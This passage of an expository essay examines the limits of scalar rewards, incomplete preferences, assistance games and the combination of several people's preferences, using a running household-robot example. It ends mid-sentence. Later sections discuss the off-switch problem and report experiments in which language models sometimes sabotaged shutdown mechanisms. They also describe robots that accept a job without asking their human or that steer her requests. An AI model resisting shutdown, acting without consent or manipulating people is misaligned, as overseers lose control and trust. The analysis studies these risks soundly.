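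A designer could choose one of the acceptable arrangements and reward only that. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal. The designer can give a reward of 1 for each action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other. But a robot with this reward would treat the opposite arrangement as a mistake, although Harriet likes it just as much.

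The problem goes away if the robot remembers the colour of the last lamp, because it can then earn a point whenever the next one differs. Bowling and colleagues show that the lamp task violates only their axiom about time. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses almost the same task and finds that *reward machines*, which attach a small memory to the reward, can express it.

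Another solution is to use several reward numbers instead of one. Miura proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that for every set of acceptable deterministic policies, there is a vector reward that characterises it. For the lamps, a designer could count red rooms and blue rooms separately and require at least one of each, which is the matched-pairs rule again.

The lamp example shows that a Markov reward needs the right state, and the designer of a CIRL game can use either solution. Adding memory makes the game larger, though. If Robbie keeps track of up to 100 paperclips and 100 staples, he has 10,201 times as many world states to consider.

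Adding memory doesn't resolve another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, in which the only acceptable policy takes a particular action in a state that the robot never reaches. A policy that takes the other action there produces the same behaviour, so no reward can separate the two. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks by assuming that policies that produce identical histories are equally good.

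However, people may reasonably care about things that never happen. Skalse and Abate study *modal* tasks, in which success depends partly on what the agent could have done. One example is making sure that it can always return to its starting point. They prove that scalar Markov rewards typically can't express such tasks. A person who wants to be able to switch her robot off, even if she never does, has a wish of this kind.

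### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough*, the best-known defence of scalar reward, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Their reward is a single number, which they say can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They treat learning with several objectives as a specialised problem. They argue that solutions to specialised problems usually don't generalise, while a solution to the general problem also covers the special cases.

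Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reverse that argument. A single number is a list with one entry, so a method that handles lists also handles single numbers, but not the reverse. This is correct, but a list of numbers doesn't determine what an agent should do. The agent also needs a rule for ranking lists, and if its ranking of lotteries under that rule satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a scalar utility gives the same ranking. Lists can therefore represent preferences that a single number can't only if those preferences violate an axiom, or if the reward depends on too little of the history.

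Their second argument is that goals change. Vacuuming was worth 9 to the person who hardly minded noise. If she has a baby and noise starts to matter more, a robot that recorded dirt and noise separately can recalculate as soon as it has the new weight, while a robot that recorded only the 9 has to start learning again. This is an advantage of keeping the list, but most CIRL robots already have it, because they are given the features and have to learn only the weights.

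Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Animals have to satisfy hunger, thirst and other drives. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. They conclude that a single signal couldn't combine these drives. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) also criticizes scalar reward but rejects this inference. Having many drives is not a problem in itself, because the state can include whatever changes their importance. For example, a reward function can give food 5 points when the animal is hungry and none when it is full. According to the paper, the drives that a single number can't represent are those with a certain form, such as a minimum that the animal must reach on average.

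The claim by Silver and colleagues holds for attitudes to risk only if the state contains enough information. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who would rather have 5 for certain than a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Suppose she values a total at its square root, so that the sure 5 is worth 2.24 to her and the gamble 1.66. If there is only one payment, the reward can be its square root. With two payments, the value of the second depends on the first, since a second payment of 11 adds 3.32 after a 0 but only 1.37 after another 11. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can't reproduce a curved function of the total like this one. It can if the state includes the running total, as in the matched-pairs game.

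### Priorities, minimums and limits

Skalse and Abate say a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies correctly, including those that choose actions at random. The reward must also use the same states as the original problem, so adding memory isn't allowed. They require the whole ranking because a learner in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy, and a reward that ranks mediocre policies wrongly may lead it to a worse one.

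The main theorem concerns a rule that ranks policies using the expected total of each of several reward functions. If any scalar reward gives the same ranking as the rule, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. So a designer who has ruled out every set of weights has also ruled out every scalar Markov reward on those states.

This excludes four rules that people might well want to use. A *lexicographic* rule ranks policies by the most important reward and uses the next one only to break ties. *Maximin* ranks each policy by its lowest total. A third rule counts how many totals reach their thresholds, and a fourth maximises one total as long as another reaches a minimum. A scalar reward can express these rules only in cases where they are almost trivial. For example, it can express maximin if the same total is always the lowest, since the others then never affect the ranking.

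The lexicographic rule violates continuity. Hausner proved in the 1950s that if preferences satisfy the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but not continuity, a list of utilities in order of priority still represents them. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on this theorem and applies it to a safety rule under which one outcome is so bad that no benefit can justify any extra chance of it.

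Suppose vacuuming is worth 5 points more than sweeping but has a small chance of injuring a baby. If the penalty for an injury is a million points, the robot will vacuum whenever that chance is below 5 in a million. A larger penalty lowers this threshold, but not to zero. If the robot has only a finite number of policies, a large enough penalty will rank them lexicographically, by risk of injury first and other rewards second. This fails if policies can randomise, because the difference in risk between two policies can then be arbitrarily small.

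Probably few people want such a rule. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that takes the more rewarding route only when both routes are equally safe. In a real house, two actions almost never carry exactly the same risk. If the robot estimates the chance of an injury at 1.00 in a billion for vacuuming and 0.99 in a billion for sweeping, it has to sweep, no matter how dirty the floor is. Strict priority is easier to defend for a command than for a risk, and recent work on assistance games uses it for shutdown instructions.

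Limits on averages violate independence. Suppose Harriet wants as much dirt removed as possible but will accept no more than 5 minutes of noise a day on average. Vacuuming one room removes 6 units in 5 minutes, and vacuuming the whole house removes 10 units in 10 minutes. She prefers one room because the whole house breaks her limit. Suppose instead that the robot tosses a coin each morning and sweeps silently on heads, which removes 4 units. If it vacuums one room on tails, it averages 5 units and 2.5 minutes a day. If it vacuums the whole house on tails, it averages 7 units and 5 minutes, so she now prefers the whole house. Adding the same silent days to both options reverses her preference, which independence rules out. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal.

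If she minds long noise on any one day, a scalar reward can easily represent that: the robot counts the minutes and loses points for each day over the limit. The impossibility applies only if she cares about the average and will accept any number of noisy days as long as there are enough quiet ones.

### Tossing a coin between extremes

The same question about averages arises with maximin, and the smallest example has three outcomes. Suppose each outcome is described by two numbers from 0 to 1, the first for how clean the house is and the second for how quiet it is. The robot can vacuum all evening, which gives (1, 0); sit still, which gives (0, 1); or sweep gently, which gives (0.45, 0.45).

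Let w be the weight on cleanliness and 1 − w the weight on quiet. The first outcome scores w, the second 1 − w and the third 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the third outcome never wins. It could win only with negative weights, which would mean that she wants a dirty, noisy house. Vamplew and colleagues regard the failure to select outcomes like this as a basic limitation of weighted sums. Maximin selects the third outcome because its lower number is 0.45, while each of the others has a 0.

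The problem comes from the options available to Robbie, which also explain his mistake with the matched pairs. The midpoint between the two extremes is 45 of each product, and the mixed batch has only 40 of each, so no weights favour it. In the original game he could make 50 of each, so some weights did favour the mixed batch.

A defender of weighted sums can reply that the robot should toss a coin and either vacuum or sit still. On average, that gives 0.5 of each, compared with 0.45 of each for gentle sweeping. Skalse and Abate apply maximin to expected totals, so the coin toss beats gentle sweeping even under their version of the rule. With equal weights, the coin toss is also among the best options under the weighted sum, but the table shows that it ranks no higher than vacuuming every time.

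| How to score an option | Vacuum | Sit still | Sweep gently | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Lower of the two averages | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Average of the lower number | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

The reply assumes that she judges by averages, which is reasonable if the robot acts many times and the benefits add up. If Robbie makes 90 paperclips one day and 90 staples the next, Harriet has 90 pairs, compared with 80 from two mixed batches. But if the choice covers only one evening, the coin toss is certain to leave the house either filthy or unbearably loud. Someone who judges each evening by whichever is worse, the dirt or the noise, would use the last row of the table and choose gentle sweeping.

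The last row satisfies all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms because it is the expected value of a single number, the lower of the two scores. A scalar reward can therefore represent it, although a weighted sum of cleanliness and quiet can't. The middle row violates independence, because it ranks vacuuming and sitting still as equally bad but a coin toss between them as better than either. It is hard to see why one person would want a gamble when she considers both results worthless. The coin toss makes more sense when cleanliness and quiet benefit different people, since it gives each of them a chance.

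### Learning several values from behaviour

Some recent methods learn the separate values first and then combine them. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn one reward function for each value, such as efficiency or sustainability, from experts' comparisons. They then use maximum-entropy IRL to infer from a person's actions how much weight she gives each value.

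In one example, a driver chooses between a short route through a congested city centre and a longer one on the highway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If the driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the totals are −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the highway. She takes the highway even though she cares more about efficiency, because it is only slightly slower and uses much less fuel.

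The experts have to report how much better one route is, not just which is better. If the robot learned an efficiency reward with every number doubled, it would still rank routes correctly by efficiency. But with the same weights, the totals would be −9.2 for the city and −9.6 for the highway, so the robot would send her through the city.

The last step again combines a person's values into one number, a weighted sum. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call this assumption strict and acknowledge that it limits which value systems the method can represent. It is convenient because the weighted total of a route is then the sum of the weighted rewards of its road segments, so standard methods can find the best route. They tested the method in two simulated settings, a burning high-rise with 1,200 states and a road network based on part of Shanghai. The simulated people also chose by weighted sums,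 so these tests can't show whether real people do, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave for future work.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns a shared list of rewards and a separate set of weights for each group of people with similar preferences. Although Vamplew was the lead author of the 2021 reply, this method also ends with a weighted sum, so the robot would still never choose the (0.45, 0.45) evening. But as he argued in 2021, keeping the values separate lets people see what the robot has learned about each one and lets the robot adapt to someone new by changing the weights.

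Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, find the weights by asking questions instead of watching behaviour. They first reduce a task to measurable quantities, such as the duration and cost of a trip, and then ask which of two invented trips the person prefers. As in the paperclip game, only the ratios between the weights matter, so n quantities leave n − 1 unknown numbers. The method chooses questions so that each answer rules out a large share of the remaining possible weights.

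The method also skips any comparison that Harriet's earlier answers already settle, so her answers never conflict, even if no weights fit her. Suppose she says that she prefers the (0.45, 0.45) evening to (1, 0). Every remaining set of non-negative weights then implies that she prefers (0, 1) to the (0.45, 0.45) evening, so the method skips that comparison. If she actually prefers the (0.45, 0.45) evening, her answer would have shown that no non-negative weights fit her. The method also requires her to pick one of the two options each time, so she can't say that she is unable to compare them.

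## Options a person cannot rank

Shi and Knox require a person to rank every pair of options. Using any scalar reward also requires that she can do this, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. This requirement is von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness axiom.

Suppose Harriet could become a lawyer or a musician. Law offers more security and music more freedom, and after much thought she doesn't consider either career better. Then the law firm improves its offer, with slightly more pay and a free evening each week. She prefers the new offer to the old one, but she still doesn't prefer it to music. If she had considered the old offer and music equally good, she would prefer the new offer to music. So she considers the old offer neither better than music, nor worse, nor equally good, and completeness fails.

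This is the small-improvement argument. In the 1980s the philosopher Joseph Raz treated this pattern as the mark of options that have no common measure. Ruth Chang later argued that such options can still be compared, and that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Under either account, a robot cannot give each career a single number.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call such pairs *preferential gaps*. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy while facing a severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that people have incomplete preferences.

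### A set of utility functions

If each career gets a score for security and a score for freedom, the old law offer might be A = (3, 1), the improved one A+ = (3.2, 1.1), and music B = (1, 3). If security has weight w and freedom 1 − w, then A beats B when w is above 0.5, and A+ beats B when w is above about 0.46. A+ beats A at every weight. If Harriet prefers one career to another only when it scores higher at every weight, she prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either law offer, which is the pattern in the argument.

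In 1962 Robert Aumann showed that, even without completeness, a single utility function can under certain conditions still give the higher number to whichever option the person prefers. But the function also ranks pairs that she doesn't. At w = 0.5, for instance, it assigns 2.15 to A+ and 2 to B. In 2004 Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that if her preferences satisfy the other axioms, a *set* of utility functions can represent them exactly. One lottery is at least as good as another when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

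Whether a pay rise could make Harriet prefer law depends on how wide the set of weights is. If it includes every weight from 0 to 1, no pay rise could, because pay doesn't count at w = 0. If the weights run only from 0.3 to 0.7, she prefers law once its security score exceeds about 5.7. The second set seems to describe most people better, since they may find a choice hard at one salary but easy at a much higher one.

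### Trading down

Defenders of completeness argue that a person with gaps in her preferences can end up worse off through her own choices. Suppose Harriet holds the improved law offer, A+. She may agree to swap it for B, because she doesn't prefer A+ to B. She may then agree to swap B for the old law offer, A, which is worse than the offer she started with. This is a *money pump*, a series of trades that a person finds acceptable one by one but that leaves her worse off. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Gustafsson (2022) gives the most extensive version of this argument, and then uses completeness to derive the other axioms.

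They also report Thornley's (2023) reply that Harriet can avoid the loss if she never accepts an option worse than one she has already turned down, so once she has given up A+ for B, she refuses A. Petersen (2023) formalized this rule for series of choices and argued that it protects people with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

Under this rule, Harriet's choices depend on her past. She may accept A if she has always been a musician, but not if she gave up A+, although she has B and receives the same offer in both cases. Gustafsson relies on the principle that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen, which rules this out. That principle seems too strict here, because remembering the lost offer does Harriet no harm and prevents a loss she can foresee. It does have some appeal, since regret about a lost offer doesn't make the remaining offers worse.

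Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that many decision theorists don't require a person's preferences to be complete. These theorists require only that some complete ranking agree with all the preferences the person does have. Harriet's preferences meet this requirement, since any fixed weight between 0 and 1 gives such a ranking.

### Unsure or undecided

Another defence is that Harriet has a complete ranking but doesn't know what it is. Perhaps her true weight on security is either 0.3 or 0.7, and she would find out which if she tried both careers.

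But uncertainty alone doesn't explain why the better offer doesn't lead her to prefer law. If she thinks the two weights are equally likely, A and B are each worth 2 on average and A+ is worth 2.15, so if she goes by the average, she should now choose law. A defender of the uncertainty explanation can answer that she has no definite probabilities for the weights, or that she wants to learn more before committing. Chang replies with a case in which there seems to be little left to learn. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds neither better. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. She has just tasted both drinks and is the authority on what she likes, so it is hard to say what she might not know.

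The two explanations call for different help. If Harriet is unsure of her ranking, a robot could arrange a month in an orchestra and a month in a law firm, then help her get whichever job she prefers. If her ranking has a gap, she may still have no preference after the two months. A standard CIRL game allows for neither case, because it assumes that the human knows θ and that θ ranks every option.

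### What a robot with one number sees

Suppose Robbie assumes that a career is worth w times its security plus 1 − w times its freedom, with a fixed w. He repeatedly asks Harriet to choose between A and B, and she picks each half the time. He concludes that she is indifferent, so w must be 0.5 and both careers must be worth 2. She also chooses A+ over A nearly every time, so he concludes that she notices a difference of 0.15. He therefore expects her to choose A+ over B just as reliably. If she keeps choosing B, he treats those choices as errors.

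*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, which Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon published in December 2025, contains a model of how a person might choose when she isn't allowed to say that she can't. She has two utilities and has to combine them in her head. She means to give the first a weight of t, but the weight she actually uses varies from one choice to the next. Let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which option x beats option y on the two utilities. The chance that she picks x is then approximately

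Φ( [t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂] / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) ),

where Φ is again the area under the bell curve and τ measures how much the weight varies. The numerator is the advantage of x at her intended weight. The denominator acts as the noise, and it is large when x is much better on one utility and much worse on the other. If x is better by similar amounts on both, there is hardly any noise.

With t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the weight is usually between 0.3 and 0.7. The table compares this model with two Boltzmann choosers who have a single utility.

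| | Chooses A over B | Chooses A+ over A | Chooses A+ over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One utility, β = 20 | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| One utility, β = 1 | 50% | 54% | 54% |
| Two utilities, varying weight | 50% | nearly 100% | 64% |

With one utility and a fixed β, the last two columns must match. If A and B are equally good, then A+ is better than each of them by the same amount, and a person who notices the improvement in one comparison should notice it in the other. So Robbie can test for a gap by improving one option slightly. If the improvement decides the choice between A+ and A but not between A+ and B, steady noise is a poor explanation. If the third row is true, ten choices between A+ and B would typically favour the third row over the first by about 100 to 1.

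The same test rules out a person who can't detect small differences in utility. If 0.15 were too little for her to notice, she would also have trouble choosing between A+ and A.

However, the test doesn't rule out every kind of noise. Xing's work on attention shows that people can be reliable in easy comparisons and unreliable in hard ones. Two versions of the same legal job are easy to compare, while a legal job and an orchestra are not, so a person with one utility could also produce the third row. To tell these cases apart, Robbie could give her more time and better information. If she then settles on one option, her earlier choices were probably noisy or uncertain; if her choices stay divided, a gap becomes more likely. He could also let her answer "I can't rank these" and see whether she says the same of A+ and B. None of this would be proof, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that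 a single reward fits any behaviour if the robot assumes the right mistakes. People rarely choose a career ten times, so the evidence would have to come from smaller decisions that involve the same values.

### Refusals that look like mistakes

Mistaking a person's inability to rank options for random error also affects whether a robot lets her switch it off. In the off-switch problem, a robot that is certain of a person's utility never defers to her if she makes mistakes. In the December model, Harriet is fully rational and has two utilities, but she looks error-prone when she is forced to choose.

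Suppose she works as a musician and Robbie could accept the improved law offer on her behalf. He is certain the offer is worth 2.15 and her present career is worth 2. If he asks, he expects her to agree 64% of the time, so asking is worth about 2.10. That is less than 2.15, so he accepts the job without asking. A robot that is uncertain about the two values might still ask, but it would have more reason to ask if it understood why she sometimes refuses.

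People who compare the outputs of language models usually have to pick one of two answers. The paper calls this way of aligning AI systems "flawed from the start", which is too sweeping. Its model shows that forced choices can hide a person's inability to rank two options, but how much harm this does depends on how often annotators face such pairs.

Their remedy is to let the person choose both options and to have the robot learn several utilities. In one example, the options are numbers from 1 to 9, and each has two hidden utilities. Option 6.8 has utilities of 9.47 and 3.05, and option 2.8 has 7.25 and 1.79, so the person chooses only 6.8, which is better on both. Option 5.2 has 9.1 and 8.88, which is slightly worse than 6.8 on the first utility and much better on the second, so the person chooses both when offered 5.2 and 6.8. From 100 such choices among 60 options, the program recovered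 the shape of both utilities.

Benavoli and colleagues had already extended the off-switch problem to several utilities in February 2025. In their version, the robot compares lists of numbers, and one action *dominates* another if it is better on every utility. They state that if the human is rational, no other action dominates deferring to her, whether or not the robot is certain of her utilities. They consider this practically the same as their single-utility result.

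It is weaker than that, because an undominated action need not be the best one. Suppose Robbie knows both of Harriet's utilities. If he accepts the law job, she gets (3.2, 1.1). If he asks, she stays with music and gets (1, 3), because the December version assumes that she keeps what she has unless the new option is clearly better. Neither result dominates the other, so Robbie is undecided. In the paper, an undecided robot takes no action, and this rule protects Harriet. If his designers had let him pick any undominated action, he could have accepted the job without asking.

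When the robot is uncertain, the claim can fail altogether. The proof applies the argument from the original off-switch game to each utility separately. This works if one option is sure to be better on both, since a rational person then gets the higher value on both. Suppose a proposed change would affect each utility by an unknown amount, and the two amounts are independent, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Going ahead has an expected value of 1 on each utility. If Robbie asks, and Harriet agrees only when both amounts are positive, the expected value is 1.40 × 0.69, or about 0.97, on each. Going ahead dominates asking because Harriet turns down changes that would gain her a lot on one utility and lose her a little on the other. Benavoli and colleagues do say that they stated their results only for cases in which one option is better than the other, which are the cases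 without a gap.

They also expect a robot to defer more often when it has several utilities to learn, because the task is harder and leaves it less certain. That is plausible, but they haven't tested it.

### Instructions that come first

A robot that compares lists can also give one entry priority over the others. The December paper does this with Harriet's command to stay on or shut down, so Robbie obeys it no matter how useful his work is.

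If her preferences about shutdown are independent of her preferences about the work, the value of an action is the sum of two parts, one for whether Robbie is on or off and one for the work. The first part has to give a bonus to whichever state she has commanded. If staying on always earned a bonus large enough to make him obey a command to stay on, it would also make him resist a command to shut down.

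The bonus also has to outweigh anything he could gain by disobeying. Suppose the best and worst ways of doing one job differ by 10 points. A bonus of 11 is enough for one job, but with three jobs he could gain up to 30 by ignoring her. No finite bonus is enough for every number of jobs. An infinite bonus would make every obedient action infinitely good, so he would have no reason to wax the floor well rather than badly. The paper therefore uses a lexicographic utility, which ranks obedience first and the quality of the work second. This is what "non-Archimedean" in its title refers to.

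They recommend that designers build in this priority instead of letting the robot learn it. If the training data don't record which command Harriet gave, the robot learns to prefer whichever state she wanted more often. A robot that has mostly heard "stay on" will then resist being switched off.

The argument assumes that the command is clear, that Harriet doesn't make mistakes about shutdown even if she makes them about the work, and that people have made stopping safe, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. The paper acknowledges that strict priority is much harder to apply to a rule such as "do not kill", which raises the same problem of tiny risks as vacuuming near a baby.

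That problem can arise again with shutdown if Robbie isn't sure whether an action, such as moving a cupboard, will weaken the signal from the switch. The rule is safest when every available action clearly either obeys the command or disobeys it.

The paper mentions experiments by Schlatter and colleagues (2025) in which several language models, including GPT-5, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over the user's messages. These results show why a reliable priority would be useful, but they don't show that the models resisted because they were maximising a utility function. The paper also leaves open how to build a lexicographic utility into such a system.

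### A good assistant instead of a good match

Replacing one utility function with several still leaves the robot trying to satisfy Harriet's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject that aim for any assistant with a broad role. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or health, and that these reasons sometimes don't settle which option is better. Preferences also change over time, and some may be ones that nobody should help satisfy. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, which builds on this critique, examined 94 papers on value alignment and found that most leave values undefined and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute.

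Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept scalar rewards for some choices. When people shop or plan a trip, they are usually willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort, so one number can be good enough. Harriet's paperclips and staples fit this description well, but her choice of career doesn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn about an AI system that steers people into particular careers because its reward function ranks careers that those people haven't ranked themselves.

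They propose modeling such choices in three steps. A person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, combines the results where she can, and then decides, possibly with some pairs still unranked. They suggest that language models could help a robot learn what concepts such as "helpful" mean, since choices alone may reveal too little about these concepts.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also see a use for gaps in the robot's own preferences. Suppose Robbie earns 5 points for a day of waxing and 2 for a day of sorting letters, and does whichever Harriet asks. If he adds up his points over the week, he has a reason to talk her into asking for waxing. Following work by Thornley, they suggest that he should rank one week above another only if Harriet makes the same requests at the same times in both. He would still prefer sorting letters well to sorting them badly, but he would have no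 preference between a week of sorting and a week of waxing, and so no reason to influence what she asks for. A shutdown command also changes his task, so giving him these preferences is an alternative to giving the command strict priority. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into a large system.

They would align a general assistant with a standard that suits its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A good assistant might describe both careers honestly, tell Harriet about the improved offer, and leave the decision to her even if it could predict what she would say under pressure. This standard gives Robbie something to do when Harriet's preferences don't settle the choice, whereas under the model with several utilities he can only do nothing.

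The proposal is much less precise than the theory it would replace. The off-switch game gives an exact condition for when a robot should ask, while "act as a good assistant would" has to be interpreted in every new case. Robbie would also have to learn the standard from people's words and behaviour, which he could misread as he misread Harriet's choice of music. A supporter of assistance games could therefore treat the standard as the unknown θ. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that uncertainty about the right objective may make a utility maximiser safe. But the robot would then need a way to represent standards that leave options unranked, and a single scalar reward can't do that.

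## One reward for many people

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people an assistant affects to agree on its standard, but those people may want different things. The 2016 game has only one human, and the robot shares her reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be interesting to extend the game to a robot that serves a group with competing objectives. They compare this to *mechanism design*, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules under which self-interested people still produce a good result.

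### A reason to exaggerate

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends cooperative inverse reinforcement learning to N people, each with a private reward function. The robot maximises some combination of these rewards, such as their sum or the smallest of them. Each person still maximises only her own reward, so she no longer shares a goal with the robot.

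Suppose Harriet, with θ = 0.6, shares an office with Tom, whose θ is 0.1. Both use whatever Robbie makes. Robbie asks each for their θ and picks the batch with the highest combined reward.

| Robbie's batch | Worth to Harriet | Worth to Tom | True total | Total if Harriet claims θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 staples | 36 | 81 | 117 | 81 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 90 paperclips | 54 | 9 | 63 | 99 |

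If Harriet and Tom are both honest, Robbie makes staples. If Harriet claims to care only about paperclips, he makes the mixed batch, which is worth 14 points more to her and 31 points less to Tom than the staples.

Other ways of combining the rewards have the same problem. Fickinger and colleagues call a rule *straightforward* if each person has one way of acting that is best whatever the others do. They use a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show that, if people care little about the demonstrations themselves, a deterministic rule is straightforward only if it lets a single person choose or limits the robot to two possible outcomes.

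People can mislead a robot with demonstrations as well as with words. A robot that runs maximum-entropy IRL on everyone's pooled demonstrations matches the average of their feature totals. If one person demonstrates 2 hours of heating, another who wants 6 can demonstrate 10 to bring the average to 6. Fickinger and colleagues tested this on a small grid with two simulated humans. The second human did best by demonstrating honestly when their interests were similar, but did better with a misleading path when their interests were opposed.

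### Lessons with consequences

In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that a computer can find the best misleading path quickly, so the difficulty of finding one won't stop people from misleading the robot. Their remedy is to make the demonstration matter to the person who gives it. Suppose a single choice is worth a whole number of points from 0 to M, and the person's own choice counts k times as much to her as the robot's. If she demonstrates anything but her favourite, she loses at least k points and can gain at most M from the robot's response. So when k is greater than M, she has no reason to mislead the robot, whatever rule it follows.

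In the original paperclip game, Harriet has so little at stake in her own round that teaching Robbie costs her only two cents. In a shared office, the same low stakes would also make it cheap to mislead him.

A smaller k also helps. Suppose three people vote on three options, with ties settled at random. One voter values the options at 0.55, 0.4 and 0.05. Of the other two, one has voted for her second choice and the other for her third. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.4. But if each voter also receives the value of the option she votes for, she loses 0.15 by voting dishonestly and gains only 0.07. In this setting, the share of possible preferences that could give someone a reason to lie falls from a third to a ninth.

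Fickinger and colleagues apply the idea to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that pranksters taught to post racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. They argue that Tay would not have learned this from people's work accounts, where such messages have consequences for the writer.

But the robot may not learn enough from honest demonstrations. Working alone, Harriet would make two paperclips and Tom two staples, and the best batch for them is 90 staples. If their values of θ were 1 and 0.4 instead, they would make the same items, but 90 paperclips would be best, with a total of 126. Knowing a person's favourite is enough when the robot serves one perfectly rational person, but when it serves several, it also needs to know how much each would lose by not getting theirs.

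Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a robot that carries out a person's choice only if she hasn't made that choice before. She then has a reason to work down her list in order, which reveals her whole ranking. With m options, the best possible total utility is at most a constant times √(m log m) times what the robot achieves. If that constant were 1, a robot with 100 options could achieve less than 5% of the best total in the worst case. Even this guarantee assumes that each person's utilities add up to the same amount.

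### The case for adding up

The best argument for adding up people's utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, states its conditions. Each individual's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and so do those of a moral observer who ranks options for the whole group. The observer also respects unanimity (a *Pareto* condition): roughly, if everyone prefers one lottery to another, so does the observer. The observer's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant:

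W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + c.

Suppose the robot can vacuum, sit still or sweep gently, and that Harriet cares only about cleanliness and Tom only about quiet. A robot that instead scores each outcome by the lower of their two utilities prefers gentle sweeping, worth 0.45 to each, to a coin toss between vacuuming and sitting still. But the coin toss is worth 0.5 on average to each, so the robot has chosen something that both consider worse.

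Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain this theorem and two of Harsanyi's other arguments for summing, and consider his contribution a candidate for the most important in ethical theory of the last century. Mongin notes that Amartya Sen and others objected to using the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism. One reason for doubt is fairness, because a weighted sum assigns the coin toss no extra value for giving Tom a chance.

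The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. The scale of each person's utility is arbitrary, so a designer has to decide how one person's scale compares with another's. Suppose Harriet's utilities for three options are 1, 0.1 and 0, and Tom's are 0, 1 and 0.9. Both scales run from 0 to 1. If the robot adds the utilities, the second option wins with a total of 1.1. If it first rescales them so that each person's utilities add up to 1, as Fickinger and colleagues assume, the first option wins by 0.91 to 0.62, even though neither person's preferences have changed.

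Watching people choose doesn't solve this either, because someone with a strong preference can still choose inconsistently out of carelessness. A robot that measured the strength of a preference by how consistently a person chose would give careful people more say.

### Rankings alone

Kenneth Arrow, another economist, thought that comparing utilities between people had no meaning, and asked what can be done with rankings alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists the conditions he placed on a rule that turns individual rankings into a social one:

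- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The social ranking is complete and transitive.
- If everyone prefers x to y, so does society.
- Society's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y.
- No single person always gets her way.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are at least three options.

This doesn't contradict Harsanyi, because a weighted sum uses more than rankings. If Harriet's θ rises from 0.6 to 1 and Tom's from 0.1 to 0.4, each person still ranks the three batches as before, but the batch with the highest total changes from staples to paperclips. Harsanyi's theorem also concerns one given set of preferences, while Arrow wanted a rule that works for every set. Sen concluded that rankings don't provide enough information for good social choices. That is persuasive for a planner who can learn how much each person stands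 to gain or lose, but a robot that sees only which option people choose is closer to the situation Arrow studied, where only rankings are available.

### Three groups in a circle

Condorcet described the best-known problem with combining rankings in the eighteenth century. Suppose three equal groups of office workers rank paperclips (A), staples (B) and rubber bands (C) as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent.

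Now suppose a program gives each product one score, s, and predicts choices by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. Odds of two to one require a difference in scores of log 2, or about 0.69. So the program needs

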